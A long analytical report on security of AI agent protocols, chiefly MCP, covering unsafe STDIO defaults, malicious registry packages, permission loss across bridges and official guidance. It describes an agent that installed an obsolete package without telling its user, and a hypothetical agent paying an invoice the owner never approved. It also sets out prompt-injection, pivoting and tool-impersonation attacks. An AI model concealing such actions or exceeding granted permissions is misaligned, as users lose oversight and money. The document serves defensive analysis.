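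"Instantly" is also too strong, because each product would have had to install the new SDK, and almost a fifth of the open-source hosts that Majeed and colleagues examined use their own client code. Stricter defaults might also have broken working products. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggested a fix would be hard to make without breaking them. Still, a safer default would have protected many developers who had never thought about the problem, with modest inconvenience to those who had.

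The weakness is better described as an unsafe default that all the official SDKs share than as a specification flaw. A product can follow every MCP rule and avoid the weakness by never letting outsiders set the command. The flaws that Lotfi and colleagues found in A2A, by contrast, remain even in products that follow its rules. Unsafe defaults don't fit neatly into the usual categories, which may be one reason nobody accepted responsibility for this one.

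### What changed after April 2026

Some developers fixed their own products. LiteLLM issued a corrected version, DocsGPT and Letta patched their official websites, and Upsonic added a warning. In its April table, OX marked three of the ten entries as patched, one as carrying a warning and six only as reported.

Anthropic changed its security policy to recommend caution with STDIO adapters, but left the code as it was. In August 2026, after the July version of MCP came out, OX Security still listed MCP among the projects whose maintainers would not patch. The July changes to sessions, sign-in and logging do not affect which local command a host may run. The November 2025 version already called for explicit consent before a client runs a local server, which helps on a laptop but not on a website that strangers can configure.

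OX, quoted by the security news site The Hacker News, said the flaw was more than an ordinary bug because "one architectural decision, made once," had spread into every language and every project that trusted the protocol. This fairly describes the risk of a dominant protocol. Because the design was shared, the maintainers of the dominant SDK could also have improved it centrally, but they chose not to, and their refusal affects as many products as a fix would have.

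The Agentic AI Foundation took over MCP a month before OX first made contact, but OX's advisory lists Anthropic, not the foundation, as having rejected the finding. Moving a protocol to a foundation does not by itself give outsiders a way to appeal such a decision.

A rival protocol might have had a stricter default, and some developers might then have switched to it. But the designers of any protocol that lets a host start local programs face the same choice of default, so several protocols could easily have had the same weakness. Differences between products mattered more. In OX Security's tests, GitHub Copilot showed an explicit warning when something tried to change the configuration, while Windsurf allowed the change without requiring a click.

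### How a registry spreads harm

A registry entry usually points to a package in a general software archive, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, or to the address of a remote server, and contains no code itself. Someone who installs a server from a registry therefore relies on the registry, the archive, the publisher and the developers of every other package the server needs. A problem with any of these can harm products that share no code.

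OX Security tested the first point by submitting a harmless package, built to show what a malicious one could do, to 11 MCP registries. Nine accepted it without review. OX says only GitHub's managed registry blocked it, and doesn't explain what happened at the eleventh. The test measured whether registries would list the package, not how many people would have installed it, and one package can't give a reliable acceptance rate. But the nine registries had different operators, and none of them reviewed the package.

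In October 2026 OX looked at what registries already listed. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article by Moshe Siman Tov Bustan that OX contributed to The Hacker News, describes 15,465 entries in five registries, which contained 5,095 different server addresses. About 2.3% of the addresses no longer worked. Six were on expired domains that anyone could buy for $4 to $12 a year, and a buyer would receive the requests of any agent still set up to use the old server.

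Bustan also warns that reviewing published code has limits, since the operator of a remote server can run code entirely different from the public repository's. The article concludes, "The protocol isn't the problem. The trust we hand it is." This is a noticeable change of emphasis from April, when OX called MCP's design a critical, systemic vulnerability.

### Packages that turned malicious

In September 2025, an npm package called postmark-mcp was found to be impersonating the email service Postmark. It worked as an MCP server for sending email, but it also sent a hidden copy of every message to an attacker. The early versions had been harmless, so a reviewer who checked it only when it was first published would have found nothing wrong.

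The Smithery case involved a platform rather than a single package. In October 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in Smithery's hosting system that had exposed more than 3,000 hosted applications and their API tokens. Smithery had already fixed the flaw, and there was no evidence that criminals had used it. Centralization lets Smithery put a sign-in gateway in front of all its servers, but it also meant that one mistake could expose them all.

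Attackers can also compromise packages that users have good reason to trust. On March 24, 2026, someone put malware into two releases of LiteLLM, which developers use to connect their products to different companies' models. The releases stole users' access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini, according to nasuy's *18,883 MCP servers. Five Chinese tech giants joined this week*. LiteLLM accounted for 57 million of the downloads in OX's total. Because it works with several model providers, choosing a different model would not have protected a developer who installed one of those releases.

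The number of people such a compromise reaches is hard to establish. CloudSEK's *AI Supply Chain Security* estimates that one compromised AI gateway package potentially exposed more than 2,500 organizations and about 434,000 automated systems for building and releasing software. CloudSEK is a security vendor, and the potentially exposed organizations could have received the package but did not necessarily lose anything.

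The largest case by downloads in 2026 involved skills, which are sets of instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an agent to do a particular job. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and later added code that stole credentials. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads. People find and install skills in much the same way as MCP servers, and these attackers waited before adding malicious code, as the postmark-mcp attacker did. To catch either attack, a registry would have to check every update.

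### Attacks that bypass registries

In late November 2026, the security company Apiiro described a campaign that stricter registries would not have stopped, because the attackers put fake MCP servers directly on GitHub. They presented the servers as tools for users of two cryptocurrency exchanges. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), a user had to download one and connect it to an agent such as Claude or Cursor. Malware then ran before the agent made its first tool call, so a request to approve that call would have come too late.

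When victims copied a cryptocurrency address, the malware replaced it with one of the attackers' own. The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900 by mid-November, but these payments are not confirmed losses, and Apiiro did not publish the number of victims. The sum is small for a campaign whose projects ranked first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might make.

The attackers reached the top of those searches by faking popularity. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on their projects, 1,222 looked batch-created. A bot had made nearly all the code changes, which made the projects seem active. The attack exploited no flaw in MCP and did not require the model to follow a planted instruction. MCP did help the attackers, because a single fake server could connect to Claude, Cursor and Cline without being rewritten.

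Even a legitimate server from a well-run registry can change without its user knowing. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test by the network security company Corelight. An administrator had set one server to a fixed release, but it ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the MCP SDK. Each time the server's environment was rebuilt, the launcher fetched the versions then current.

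Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogs and its own lab, and found that 23 of them, when installed as recommended, fetched fresh packages from a public archive. A poisoned release may be available for only minutes or hours, but frequent fetching raises the chance that some users will download it. In June 2026, a worm on PyPI affected packages with MCP-related names and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

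Corelight then froze five servers completely, and their packages did not change across 457 starts over two weeks. But freezing also blocks corrections. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Users face the same choice between speed and caution as with CrowdStrike's updates.

Some agents skip registries because they already have a package name. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes Glow Labs' research into sessions in which agents installed or suggested obsolete MCP servers. In 98% of these sessions, the agent seems to have taken the name from the model's training data. Glow Labs studied only sessions involving obsolete servers, so the figure doesn't show how often agents install or suggest them.

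Many of the packages were examples that Anthropic had published and then archived in May 2025. Researchers found four serious flaws in the archived servers, including one that lets a malicious web page run commands on the user's computer through a server meant only for browsing. The maintainers said they would not release a fix from that repository. Since July 2025, developers and their agents have downloaded the obsolete packages in Glow Labs' count more than 17.3 million times. Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaws.

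The pattern appeared in products from several companies and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In one session, an agent looked up the package, learned that it was obsolete, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow said that the makers of agent products could refuse such packages, but that "it works only if every harness does it." Correcting the packages themselves would protect everyone who still uses them, but as with STDIO, the people who could do this have declined.

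### How the official MCP Registry checks publishers

The official MCP Registry opened in September 2025 as a common source for other directories. Model Context Protocol (2025) said that developers would publish information about their own servers there, and that marketplaces would adapt this information for their users. The registry is still officially a preview. Hosts are supposed to use a marketplace or a company's private registry that builds on it, rather than read it directly.

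The registry's main check is whether a publisher may use a given server name. A publisher who signs in with GitHub can use a name that contains their GitHub username. To use a name based on a web domain, the publisher must prove control of the domain by adding a record to its settings or a file to its website. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation, any member of a GitHub organization could once publish under the organization's name, but now only an owner can. This prevents a junior employee, or someone who has stolen that employee's account, from replacing the company's servers.

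The registry leaves security scanning to the package archives below it and the marketplaces above it, according to Model Context Protocol's overview. The maintainers remove malware when they learn of it, but under Model Context Protocol's moderation policy, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation." If the marketplaces don't scan either, as OX's test suggests, only the archives' scanning remains, and one of those archives, npm, hosted postmark-mcp.

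The name check would have made some of these attacks harder. The attacker behind postmark-mcp could not have published under Postmark's domain, but could still have listed the package under a personal GitHub name, and a user in a hurry might not have noticed the difference. The check would not have stopped someone who had taken over the real LiteLLM project, because a stolen publishing account passes it. It also does not protect against expired domains, because a new owner can prove control just as the old one did.

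Researchers have also found flaws in the registry's own software. When another service limited the registry's requests, the registry skipped checking whether a publisher owned a software image (Tenable, *CVE-2026-45781*). The publisher could then list someone else's image under their own name. GCVE's *GHSA-2V5F-5R6W-P67R* (2026) rates this flaw as low severity, and the maintainers fixed it.

A more worrying flaw affected organizations that run their own copies of the registry software. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) reports that an attacker who controlled one copy could gain the right to publish on another in someone else's name. The registries were not fully independent because they accepted the same sign-in tokens. DROWN similarly resulted from two protocols sharing a key. A third flaw, listed by releasealert.dev, let one malicious entry affect everyone who visited the registry's homepage.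 The maintainers have fixed it too.

### One guarded registry or many weak ones

OX's test shows why having more registries gives little protection against malicious submissions. Submitting a package takes almost no effort, so an attacker can try every registry and needs only one to accept it. If users had been divided equally among the 11 registries, about 82% of them could have found OX's package in the registry they used, compared with none if they had all used GitHub's. Users' protection depended on the quality of their registry's checks, and the number of registries mattered only because users who didn't know about those checks would probably have chosen badly.

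Having several registries does limit the damage when an intruder breaks into one of them. The Smithery flaw, for example, could not have exposed applications hosted elsewhere. If there were only one registry, however well guarded, an intruder might be able to change the entry for every popular server. The same trade-off applies to protocols, but the benefit of having separate registries depends on their not copying from one another.

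The official registry encourages marketplaces to copy its entries. Its documentation describes them collecting new ones regularly, perhaps once an hour, so a malicious entry could appear in many marketplaces on the same day. Each marketplace could stop it with its own review, even if the official registry had missed it. If none did, a user who compared three marketplaces would see the same entry in all three and might take that as a sign that it was safe.

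GitHub's registry is the best example of a guarded one, but it may not be easy to copy. According to Augment Code, which makes a coding assistant, it uses signals from code repositories to decide what to include. The fake cryptocurrency tools had many invented signals of that kind, which fooled GitHub's own search. A registry that relied on popularity alone could be fooled the same way. Careful human review would be harder to fool, but it takes time, and developers waiting for approval could send users straight to their repositories, where no registry checks anything.

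The strongest arrangement is probably a shared check on who owns a name, combined with several independent code reviews. The shared check saves each marketplace from verifying ownership itself, and separate reviews give more chances to catch a malicious package. MCP has the shared check. Independent reviews exist in places such as GitHub's registry and an agent exchange that began checking submissions for changing dependencies after Corelight contacted it. Removing an entry after people have installed the server is a poor substitute, because it doesn't uninstall the server from their computers.

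## Evidence on what happens where protocols meet

A company that uses more than one agent protocol usually needs a bridge, a program that receives a request under one protocol and makes a matching request under another. Protocols differ in how they identify agents and limit permissions, so a bridge can lose information that protected the user. But having several protocols may also improve safety if an attack on one protocol fails to reach agents that use another, which is called containment.

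### Four ways to identify an agent

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares the designs of MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP. For each protocol, the researchers rated the likelihood and impact of twelve risks from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two ratings, counting a score of 6 or 9 as high. They based the ratings on their reading of the designs because there were few incidents to draw on. Many of the differences concern how each protocol establishes who an agent or server is.

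| Protocol | Basis of identity | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | The name and description of a server or tool | Two servers can offer tools with the same name |
| A2A | An agent card, with OAuth tokens for callers | Operators write their own cards, and names need not be unique |
| Agora | The agent's own statement | Proof of identity is optional |
| ANP | An identifier that others can verify cryptographically | Checks may not cover other software the agent relies on |

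During setup, ANP had the lowest risk overall, A2A was in the middle, and MCP and Agora had the highest. A company that chose ANP for sensitive work for this reason could lose much of the advantage by connecting it to a protocol that accepts weaker proof.

Anbiaee and colleagues warn that combining protocols with such different assumptions allows confusion, downgrade and relay attacks. For example, a vegetable supplier's agent might have a verified ANP identity, while a bridge also makes it available to Agora agents under the name Green Farm.

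- In a confusion attack, a dishonest Agora agent also calls itself Green Farm, and a restaurant's agent mistakes it for the verified supplier.
- In a downgrade attack, an attacker who cannot forge the ANP identity gets the restaurant's agent to use Agora instead, where nobody has to prove anything.
- In a relay attack, the attacker forwards a genuine message from the supplier to an agent it was not meant for. That agent accepts it because the bridge dropped the name of the intended recipient.

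DROWN and ALPACA show that attacks across protocols can work, but Anbiaee and colleagues mention similar attacks on agent protocols in only one passage and did not test them. They recommend that every bridge translate identity, capabilities and origin in a fixed way, and tie each message to the protocol it came from.

The paper's one experiment used only MCP. It connected a simulated payment assistant to a legitimate server and a malicious one, which both offered a payment tool with the same name. When the assistant used the first match in its list, the malicious server received all 100 requests if it was listed first and none if it was listed second. When the two tools had identical descriptions and the assistant chose at random, the malicious server received 52 of 100 requests.

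These results follow almost directly from the selection rules. They show that MCP allows a client to pick the wrong provider, but they don't show how often real products do. Shared names are common, though. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and found 775 tools whose names collided with others, including "search", which appeared on 32 servers. Claude Code avoids the problem by adding a unique prefix to each tool's name, and OpenAI's agent SDK stops with an error when names collide. A bridge that combines tools and agents from several protocols in one list would need similar protection.

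### How a permission loses its limits

Suppose a restaurant owner wants an agent to check invoices. The accounting system has an MCP server, and the owner signs in and approves a token that lets the restaurant's manager agent read invoices for one hour. The token does not allow payments. The owner's host application would also ask before making any payment.

The manager agent delegates the work through A2A to a bookkeeping firm's agent. The manager agent should not hand over its token, so the firm uses a bridge with its own access to the accounting system. That access lets the bridge both read and pay invoices, since the firm sometimes does both.

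| Limit set by the owner | Where it was enforced under MCP | What reaches the bookkeeping agent through A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices only | The token | A sentence in the task, if the manager agent includes it |
| One hour | The token | Nothing, since the bridge's access lasts longer |
| Ask before any payment | The owner's host | Nothing, since the request no longer passes through that host |

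The bookkeeping agent then finds an overdue invoice and pays it. It may have misjudged the task, or the invoice may have contained a planted instruction. The bridge's credentials are valid, so the accounting system accepts the payment. Each system has followed its own rules, but the owner was never asked to approve the payment.

If *U* is the set of actions the owner allowed and *B* is the set the bridge's credentials allow, the agent should be limited to the actions in both sets, *U* ∩ *B*. In this example, that means reading invoices. Once the owner's limits are lost, the agent can do everything in *B*. With more handovers, each company's limits should apply on top of the earlier ones, so the agent's permissions can never widen.

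Zou and colleagues propose enforcing this with signed credentials. Each stage, from the agent's developer to the running agent, could remove permissions but not add any, even if somebody later misconfigured a policy. Their paper reports no tests of the design. Both protocols, or the bridge between them, would have to support the same credentials.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, found a similar loss of consent using mathematical models of five ways to connect agent systems. They used a program to search for sequences of events that broke any of 21 safety rules, and it found violations of 20. In one model, an operation that needed consent under the first protocol could avoid the check by going through a second protocol that had no consent mechanism. In others, credentials leaked from one system to the next, or the actions of the bridge between the protocols appeared in neither protocol's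 audit records.

The count of 20 out of 21 sounds worse than it is because none of the protocols specifies how a bridge must behave, which left the models free to include bridges that behave badly. The result shows that the protocols' rules don't prevent these failures, but not how many real bridges have them. The models also had only two or three agents, and Zheng and Zhang withheld their tests on real software while developers dealt with the findings. For MCP, the paper cites the original 2024 specification.

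The worst of the five arrangements was a chain in which one tool server passes requests to another. All five rules for it failed, even though it involved no rival protocols. Lotfi and colleagues likewise found that A2A can lose track of who made a request when agents delegate along a chain. Choosing one protocol would therefore not by itself preserve the owner's limits. It would let one group of maintainers define how limits are passed on, whereas with two protocols both groups would have to agree.

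### Five servers with the same flaw

In 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin made two claims about MCP that are easy to confuse. The first is about server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw in individual servers. An MCP server with this flaw receives a web address, or part of one, from an agent and fetches it without checking where it leads. An outsider who influences the agent can use the server to reach a company's internal systems.

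Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organizations fixed this flaw after hearing from Mohiuddin: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Mohiuddin also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, have unresolved findings.

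Google's case is the best documented. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases followed redirects without checking their destination. Google rated the severity at 8.0 out of 10. Mohiuddin is the main source for the other four fixes, and says JPMorgan confirmed its flaw and rated it medium severity.

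The five fixes show that experienced teams make this mistake, but not how often, because Mohiuddin was looking for it and the reports do not give the number of servers he examined. According to CloudTweaks (2026), BlueRock Security found a similar exposure in 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers. CloudTweaks cautions that this figure covers one pattern in one collection of servers and is not an industry-wide rate.

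### Instructions that keep their authority

Mohiuddin's second claim concerns an attack he calls protocol pivoting. An attacker plants an instruction in something one agent reads, and that agent passes it to another agent or protocol as though it were legitimate work. Because the second agent trusts the first, the instruction carries the first agent's authority even though it came from an outsider.

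The May 2026 preprint *Protocol Pivoting* describes three ways an attack can pivot from one protocol to another. It can start in MCP and gain authority through A2A, start with an impostor A2A agent and reach MCP tools, or use text from one protocol to influence behavior in another. In the invoice example, a planted instruction would pivot if the manager agent read it through MCP and then sent it to the bookkeeping agent in an A2A task.

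The evidence for this claim is much thinner. Mohiuddin, writing as Anas Mohiuddin Syed, presented it to standards developers in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). The document describes the path an attack could take but leaves it for further analysis. His automated scanner looks for flaws in single MCP servers, and he had tried it only on test servers built to contain them. The document is an individual draft that no Internet Engineering Task Force group had adopted, as its status page shows.

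None of the five fixes is evidence of pivoting, because each corrected a server that fetched addresses without proper checks, a flaw that can do harm even with one agent and one protocol. The two problems could combine if a pivoting instruction told a vulnerable server to fetch an internal address. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, a French news article, describes them as a single sequence of this kind. But fixing the server would not stop instructions from passing between agents, and better checks between agents would not protect the server from anyone else who could call it.

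### A protocol problem or a common habit

Security specialists have long known about both errors. *Otto Support*, by the security company Bishop Fox, calls SSRF one of the "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging," and Google's flaw has the same standard classification as SSRF in any other web software. Pivoting resembles the confused deputy problem. *The scary part isn't "new AI," it's old trust mistakes*, by the anonymous blogger claudenews (2026), describes pivoting as prompt injection in spirit and reports that experts quoted by Ars Technica disagreed about whether it was new.

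Mohiuddin predicted in May that if MCP had a structural problem, teams with no common code or owner would all produce the same flaw. The five fixes fit that prediction, but they would fit equally well if programmers in general tended to forget this check, so they can't establish whether the problem is structural.

The error in JPMorgan's documentation server seems to have come from habit. The server had two tools that fetched content. One checked addresses against a list of approved sites, while the other fetched any address it received. Both used MCP, so the protocol did not make the error unavoidable. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers.

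A lack of rules doesn't fully explain the problem either, since at least some developers missed a rule that existed. Syed's draft says that MCP has no binding security requirements, but MCP's authorization rules contain many. Vulners' *CVE-2026-45609* describes an MCP security library for Spring AI, a toolkit for Java programmers. The library left out SSRF protections that the entry calls mandatory under MCP's security specifications.

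Other flaws do have a shared cause. *MCP Security Research* reports that the official Python and TypeScript SDKs fetched an address supplied by a server during sign-in without checking it, which also affected Claude Desktop and Claude Code. The sign-in process gives the client a reason to fetch the address, and many products lack the check because they use the SDKs. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate, which suggests somebody else had found the flaw first.

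Developers' habit of not checking the addresses their software requests is the better explanation for the five server fixes, though MCP probably makes the habit more dangerous. In an ordinary web service, a programmer often decides which addresses the software will request, whereas in an MCP server, a model may choose the address after reading text from a stranger. Splitting developers among several protocols would not teach them to check addresses. A dominant protocol's SDKs could at least offer a safe way to fetch them, although server developers would have to use it instead of their usual web library.

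### One service, three routes

Agents can also avoid a protocol's controls by reaching the same service another way. Microsoft's researchers considered adding GitHub's MCP server to Magentic-One, a system of specialized agents that work together. The agents could already use GitHub through a browser or terminal commands, so with the server added they would have to choose among three routes each time.

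Giving the agents permission to use the MCP tool would not sign them in to GitHub in the browser. The agents could also end up with different understandings of the work, because switching to another version of the code in the browser would not switch it in the terminal. Microsoft presents this as a cause of wasted effort and failed tasks, but did not test it as a security problem.

Separate permissions protect users as long as each one is denied until someone grants it. A thief who steals an MCP token can't automatically use the browser session. But withdrawing or refusing permission on one route can leave another open. If a user cancels the MCP token but stays signed in on the browser, an agent could finish the same job there. A company could also block a tool at its MCP gateway and leave the equivalent terminal command available. To stop an action completely, the service itself has to block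 it on every route.

Logs have the same limitation, because a protocol's logs don't cover what agents do outside it. Records of MCP traffic can also be misleading. MCP has a field for marking a failed tool call, but many servers describe the failure in ordinary text and leave the field set to "no error." Of 5,983 results without an error mark in Microsoft's survey, a language model judged that 3,536 described errors. A log based on that field would have recorded all of these as successes. Servers interpret the same field differently, so there is fragmentation even within one protocol.

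### Two ways to record consent to a payment

Payments are a clearer case of rival standards with overlapping functions. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol. AP2 focuses on proving that a user authorized a payment, while the Agentic Commerce Protocol covers the whole checkout. Both have to give a merchant some reason to believe the user agreed.

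In the first version of AP2, the main record of consent is a mandate, a statement that the user signs cryptographically. If the user is present, the mandate lists the exact items and price. If the agent will buy something later, the user signs the conditions for the purchase, such as a maximum price. The merchant or payment company can check the signature if there is a dispute.

In the first version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the user confirms a purchase in an assistant such as ChatGPT, and a payment company issues a payment token that works only for one merchant, up to a set amount and until a set time. These limits prevent much of the harm a thief or a confused agent could do. But the token does not include the user's signature on the order, so proving what the user saw and approved depends more on the records of the assistant's operator.

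A bridge between the two would lose something in either direction. Suppose a user signs an AP2 mandate for two adjacent concert seats under $300. The token could preserve the $300 limit but has no standard field for the seating condition. In the other direction, a bridge could not create the user's signature from a token. It could only sign its own statement that the user had agreed, so the merchant would have to trust the bridge.

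The two designs protect against different failures. AP2's signature gives better evidence in a dispute, and the token gives the payment company simple limits to enforce before money moves. A single standard could require both. With two standards, a merchant that wants business from all agents has to accept both kinds of record, and an attacker can choose whichever one the merchant checks less carefully.

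### Whether separation has contained an attack

No publicly documented incident appears to show an attack on one agent protocol failing to spread because other agents used a different one.

*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in the MCP server of Mittwald, a German web host, read the session tokens of customers who used it and compromised 56 customer projects. The damage was limited, but other companies' MCP servers did not share the flaw, so the boundary lay between separately operated products that used the same protocol rather than between two protocols.

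A flaw in shared code can spread much further. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports a flaw that could have exposed credentials in products built on the affected versions. The maintainers have released fixes. An agent built on a different protocol and different code would have avoided the flaw, but an MCP agent with independently written client software might have avoided it too. This kind of containment, which Heartbleed and Ethereum also demonstrated, does not require a second protocol.

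Some attacks bypass protocol boundaries. *AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and attributed all four to the same underlying flaw. The targets included Claude for Chrome, which works in a browser, and agents' stored memory. Separate tool protocols would give little protection against attacks that enter by those routes. These were research demonstrations, though, so they don't show how often criminals succeed this way.

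The earlier worked example can show how reliable the separation would need to be. On the squared measure, expected harm was 0.1 with one protocol, 0.0325 with four separate groups, and 0.344 if a flaw in any protocol exposed everyone, as it would if every agent supported every protocol. If *q* is the probability that bridges let an attack spread to all four groups, expected harm is about 0.0325 + 0.311*q*. Four groups are therefore worse than one protocol if *q* exceeds about 22%. If harm is proportional to the number of agents exposed, any chance of spreading makes four groups worse than one protocol.

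Nobody has measured *q*. Zheng and Zhang's models suggest that the protocols do little to keep it low, but a careful company could lower it by using separate credentials for each protocol and having its agents treat messages from a bridge as untrusted.

The lack of a documented case of containment is only weak evidence that containment doesn't work. MCP has no rival of comparable size for connecting agents to tools, so there have been few chances to see an attack stop at the border between two such protocols. Companies also have little reason to report attacks that never reached them. In a convincing case, attackers would exploit a flaw in one protocol and try but fail to cross a bridge to a rival protocol, where agents doing the same job would remain safe.

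## What official bodies and experts recommend

Government agencies and standards bodies have published a good deal of advice on agent protocols, but none of it measures whether one protocol is safer than several. The advice is expert judgment, and most of the bodies giving it have a stake in the outcome. It also draws on published research. For example, the NSA cites Maloyan and Namiot's paper, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

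### The NSA on MCP

In May 2026, the NSA made nine recommendations to organizations that use MCP. The agency is responsible for protecting US national security systems and the companies that supply the military, so it has reason to be more cautious than most businesses.

Only one of the nine, signing messages, works much better if the protocol itself changes. MCP relies on TLS to protect messages in transit, but the messages contain no proof of who wrote them or when. The NSA recommends adding a cryptographic signature, an expiry time and data that lets the recipient recognize a repeated message. Without these, someone with a copy of a valid request might be able to submit it again. A server can check a signature only if it knows the client's format. Two companies could agree on a format themselves, but a shared specification could settle it for everyone. Like AttestMCP, signatures would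 not stop prompt injection.

The NSA also criticized gaps in MCP that its recommendations don't fill. MCP has no standard way for a client and server to exchange role-based permissions when they connect, such as permission to read records but not delete them. It also doesn't require tokens to expire, and it doesn't specify how to revoke them. The NSA's concern about stolen session identifiers now applies only to servers running MCP versions from before July 2026.

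Most of the other eight recommendations are defenses outside the protocol. The NSA advises companies to group tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that a weather tool and a tool for health records never share an environment. It also advises them to run servers that handle private data on their own machines and to send outgoing connections through a proxy that allows only listed destinations. Each tool should run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks access to files and networks the tool doesn't need. Companies should also log the exact parameters of every call, keep an inventory of their MCP software, and scan their networks for unapproved servers.

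One of the NSA's examples shows why these measures matter under any protocol. Users of GitHub's MCP server gave its tools blanket access to their private and public code, so a compromised tool could read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. Narrower permissions would have prevented this, and a second protocol with equally broad permissions would have had the same problem.

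None of the NSA's nine recommendations is to use a second protocol, but the NSA was advising organizations that had already chosen MCP, which it calls the de facto standard. So this doesn't mean that the NSA considers a single protocol safer.

### The joint guidance of six agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They released it on April 30, according to an NSA (2026) press release. The NSA is one of the six, so this guidance and the NSA's own advice on MCP are not independent opinions.

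The agencies' most cautious recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many organizations already go beyond this. The NSA reports that finance and legal companies use MCP in production.

Little of the guidance concerns what a protocol should require. The agencies want messages to include a way to check that nobody has altered or replayed them. They also want tool descriptions to follow a consistent format and avoid persuasive language, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A specification could define the format, but a program would have trouble deciding whether a description is too persuasive.

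Most of the advice is for the organizations that build and run agents. Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and the organization should keep a registry of approved agents and refuse access to any others. Every request should go through a policy decision point, a central service that decides whether to allow an action. In the agencies' example, an operator checks a customer support agent's permissions only when the agent starts. An attacker later compromises a scheduling component, and the agent uses its old approval to reach sensitive account functions. Checking permissions on each request could have prevented this.

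In the same guidance, the agencies tell organizations to avoid single points of failure, and a central decision point is one. To address this, they recommend overlapping controls and several independent monitoring systems that check one another. They also suggest having redundant agents validate each other's work, but agents built on the same model can make the same mistake, so this protection is weaker than it sounds.

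The agencies consider the relevant standards immature. Until standards and testing improve, they advise organizations to put resilience and the ability to reverse an agent's actions ahead of efficiency. This advice is a reason not to depend too heavily on any agent protocol, dominant or not.

### NIST's position

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more concerned about fragmentation. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026), NIST warned that without reliable agents that can work together, innovators may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption." It is worried more that companies will not use agents than that fragmentation will make agents less secure. NIST also says it wants to cement US dominance in the technology, so its preference for common standards is partly industrial policy.

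NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes voluntary guidelines, research on security and identity, and work to reduce barriers to interoperable protocols. NIST leaves the writing of standards to industry and open-source projects and is not forcing companies to converge on one protocol.

NIST has not chosen MCP over rival protocols either. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists MCP first among six standards that NIST is considering for a demonstration project, but the others mostly deal with identity and access and do not compete with it. The project would show companies how to apply these standards with commercial products, and would produce a practice guide instead of a new protocol. It would initially cover only agents inside an organization and leave out those from untrusted outside sources,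 so a restaurant that buys from unfamiliar suppliers through an agent would get little help with its hardest problem, which is dealing with those suppliers' agents.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November 10 conference session. The description still called the project "planned."

NIST gave more specific advice in an August post, *Back to the Future*, which argues that many security problems with agents are old ones. People share their passwords with agents, give them keys that never expire, and grant far more access than a task requires. The post recommends building on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives programs cryptographic identities. Booth and colleagues (2026) published a follow-up, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, on October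 27.

Engineers have had years to find flaws in older standards, which is an advantage of reusing them instead of inventing new ones. But a serious flaw in a shared standard such as OAuth, or in a popular OAuth library, could affect agents on every protocol that uses it.

NIST also warns about consent fatigue. Attackers have long sent people repeated sign-in requests until they approve one, and an agent that asks for permission too often can wear users down in the same way. This weakens the case for reducing risk by having the protocol require more prompts. Setting limits on the agent before it starts would leave fewer decisions to a tired user.

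### Bodies that write standards

The OpenID Foundation, whose members include technology companies, banks and security vendors, maintains OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard. One of its groups published a white paper on AI and identity on October 7, 2025. In a reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the paper as a call to action. In the reply, the group expresses concern that people expect detailed control over what agents may do, but the identity systems that would provide it are still maturing. The foundation would benefit if companies closed this gap with its standards. One of these standards, AuthZEN, gives programs a common way to ask an outside service whether to allow an action, and NIST mentioned it favorably in its August post.

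The FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, wants a common standard for purchases made by AI agents. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues that a merchant should be able to verify cryptographically that a person authorized an agent's purchase and set its limits. Shikiar cites forecasts that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion in transactions by 2030. The forecasts explain why companies care about a common standard, but they aren't evidence that it would be secure. NIST says FIDO's work on credentials for agents is in its early phases.

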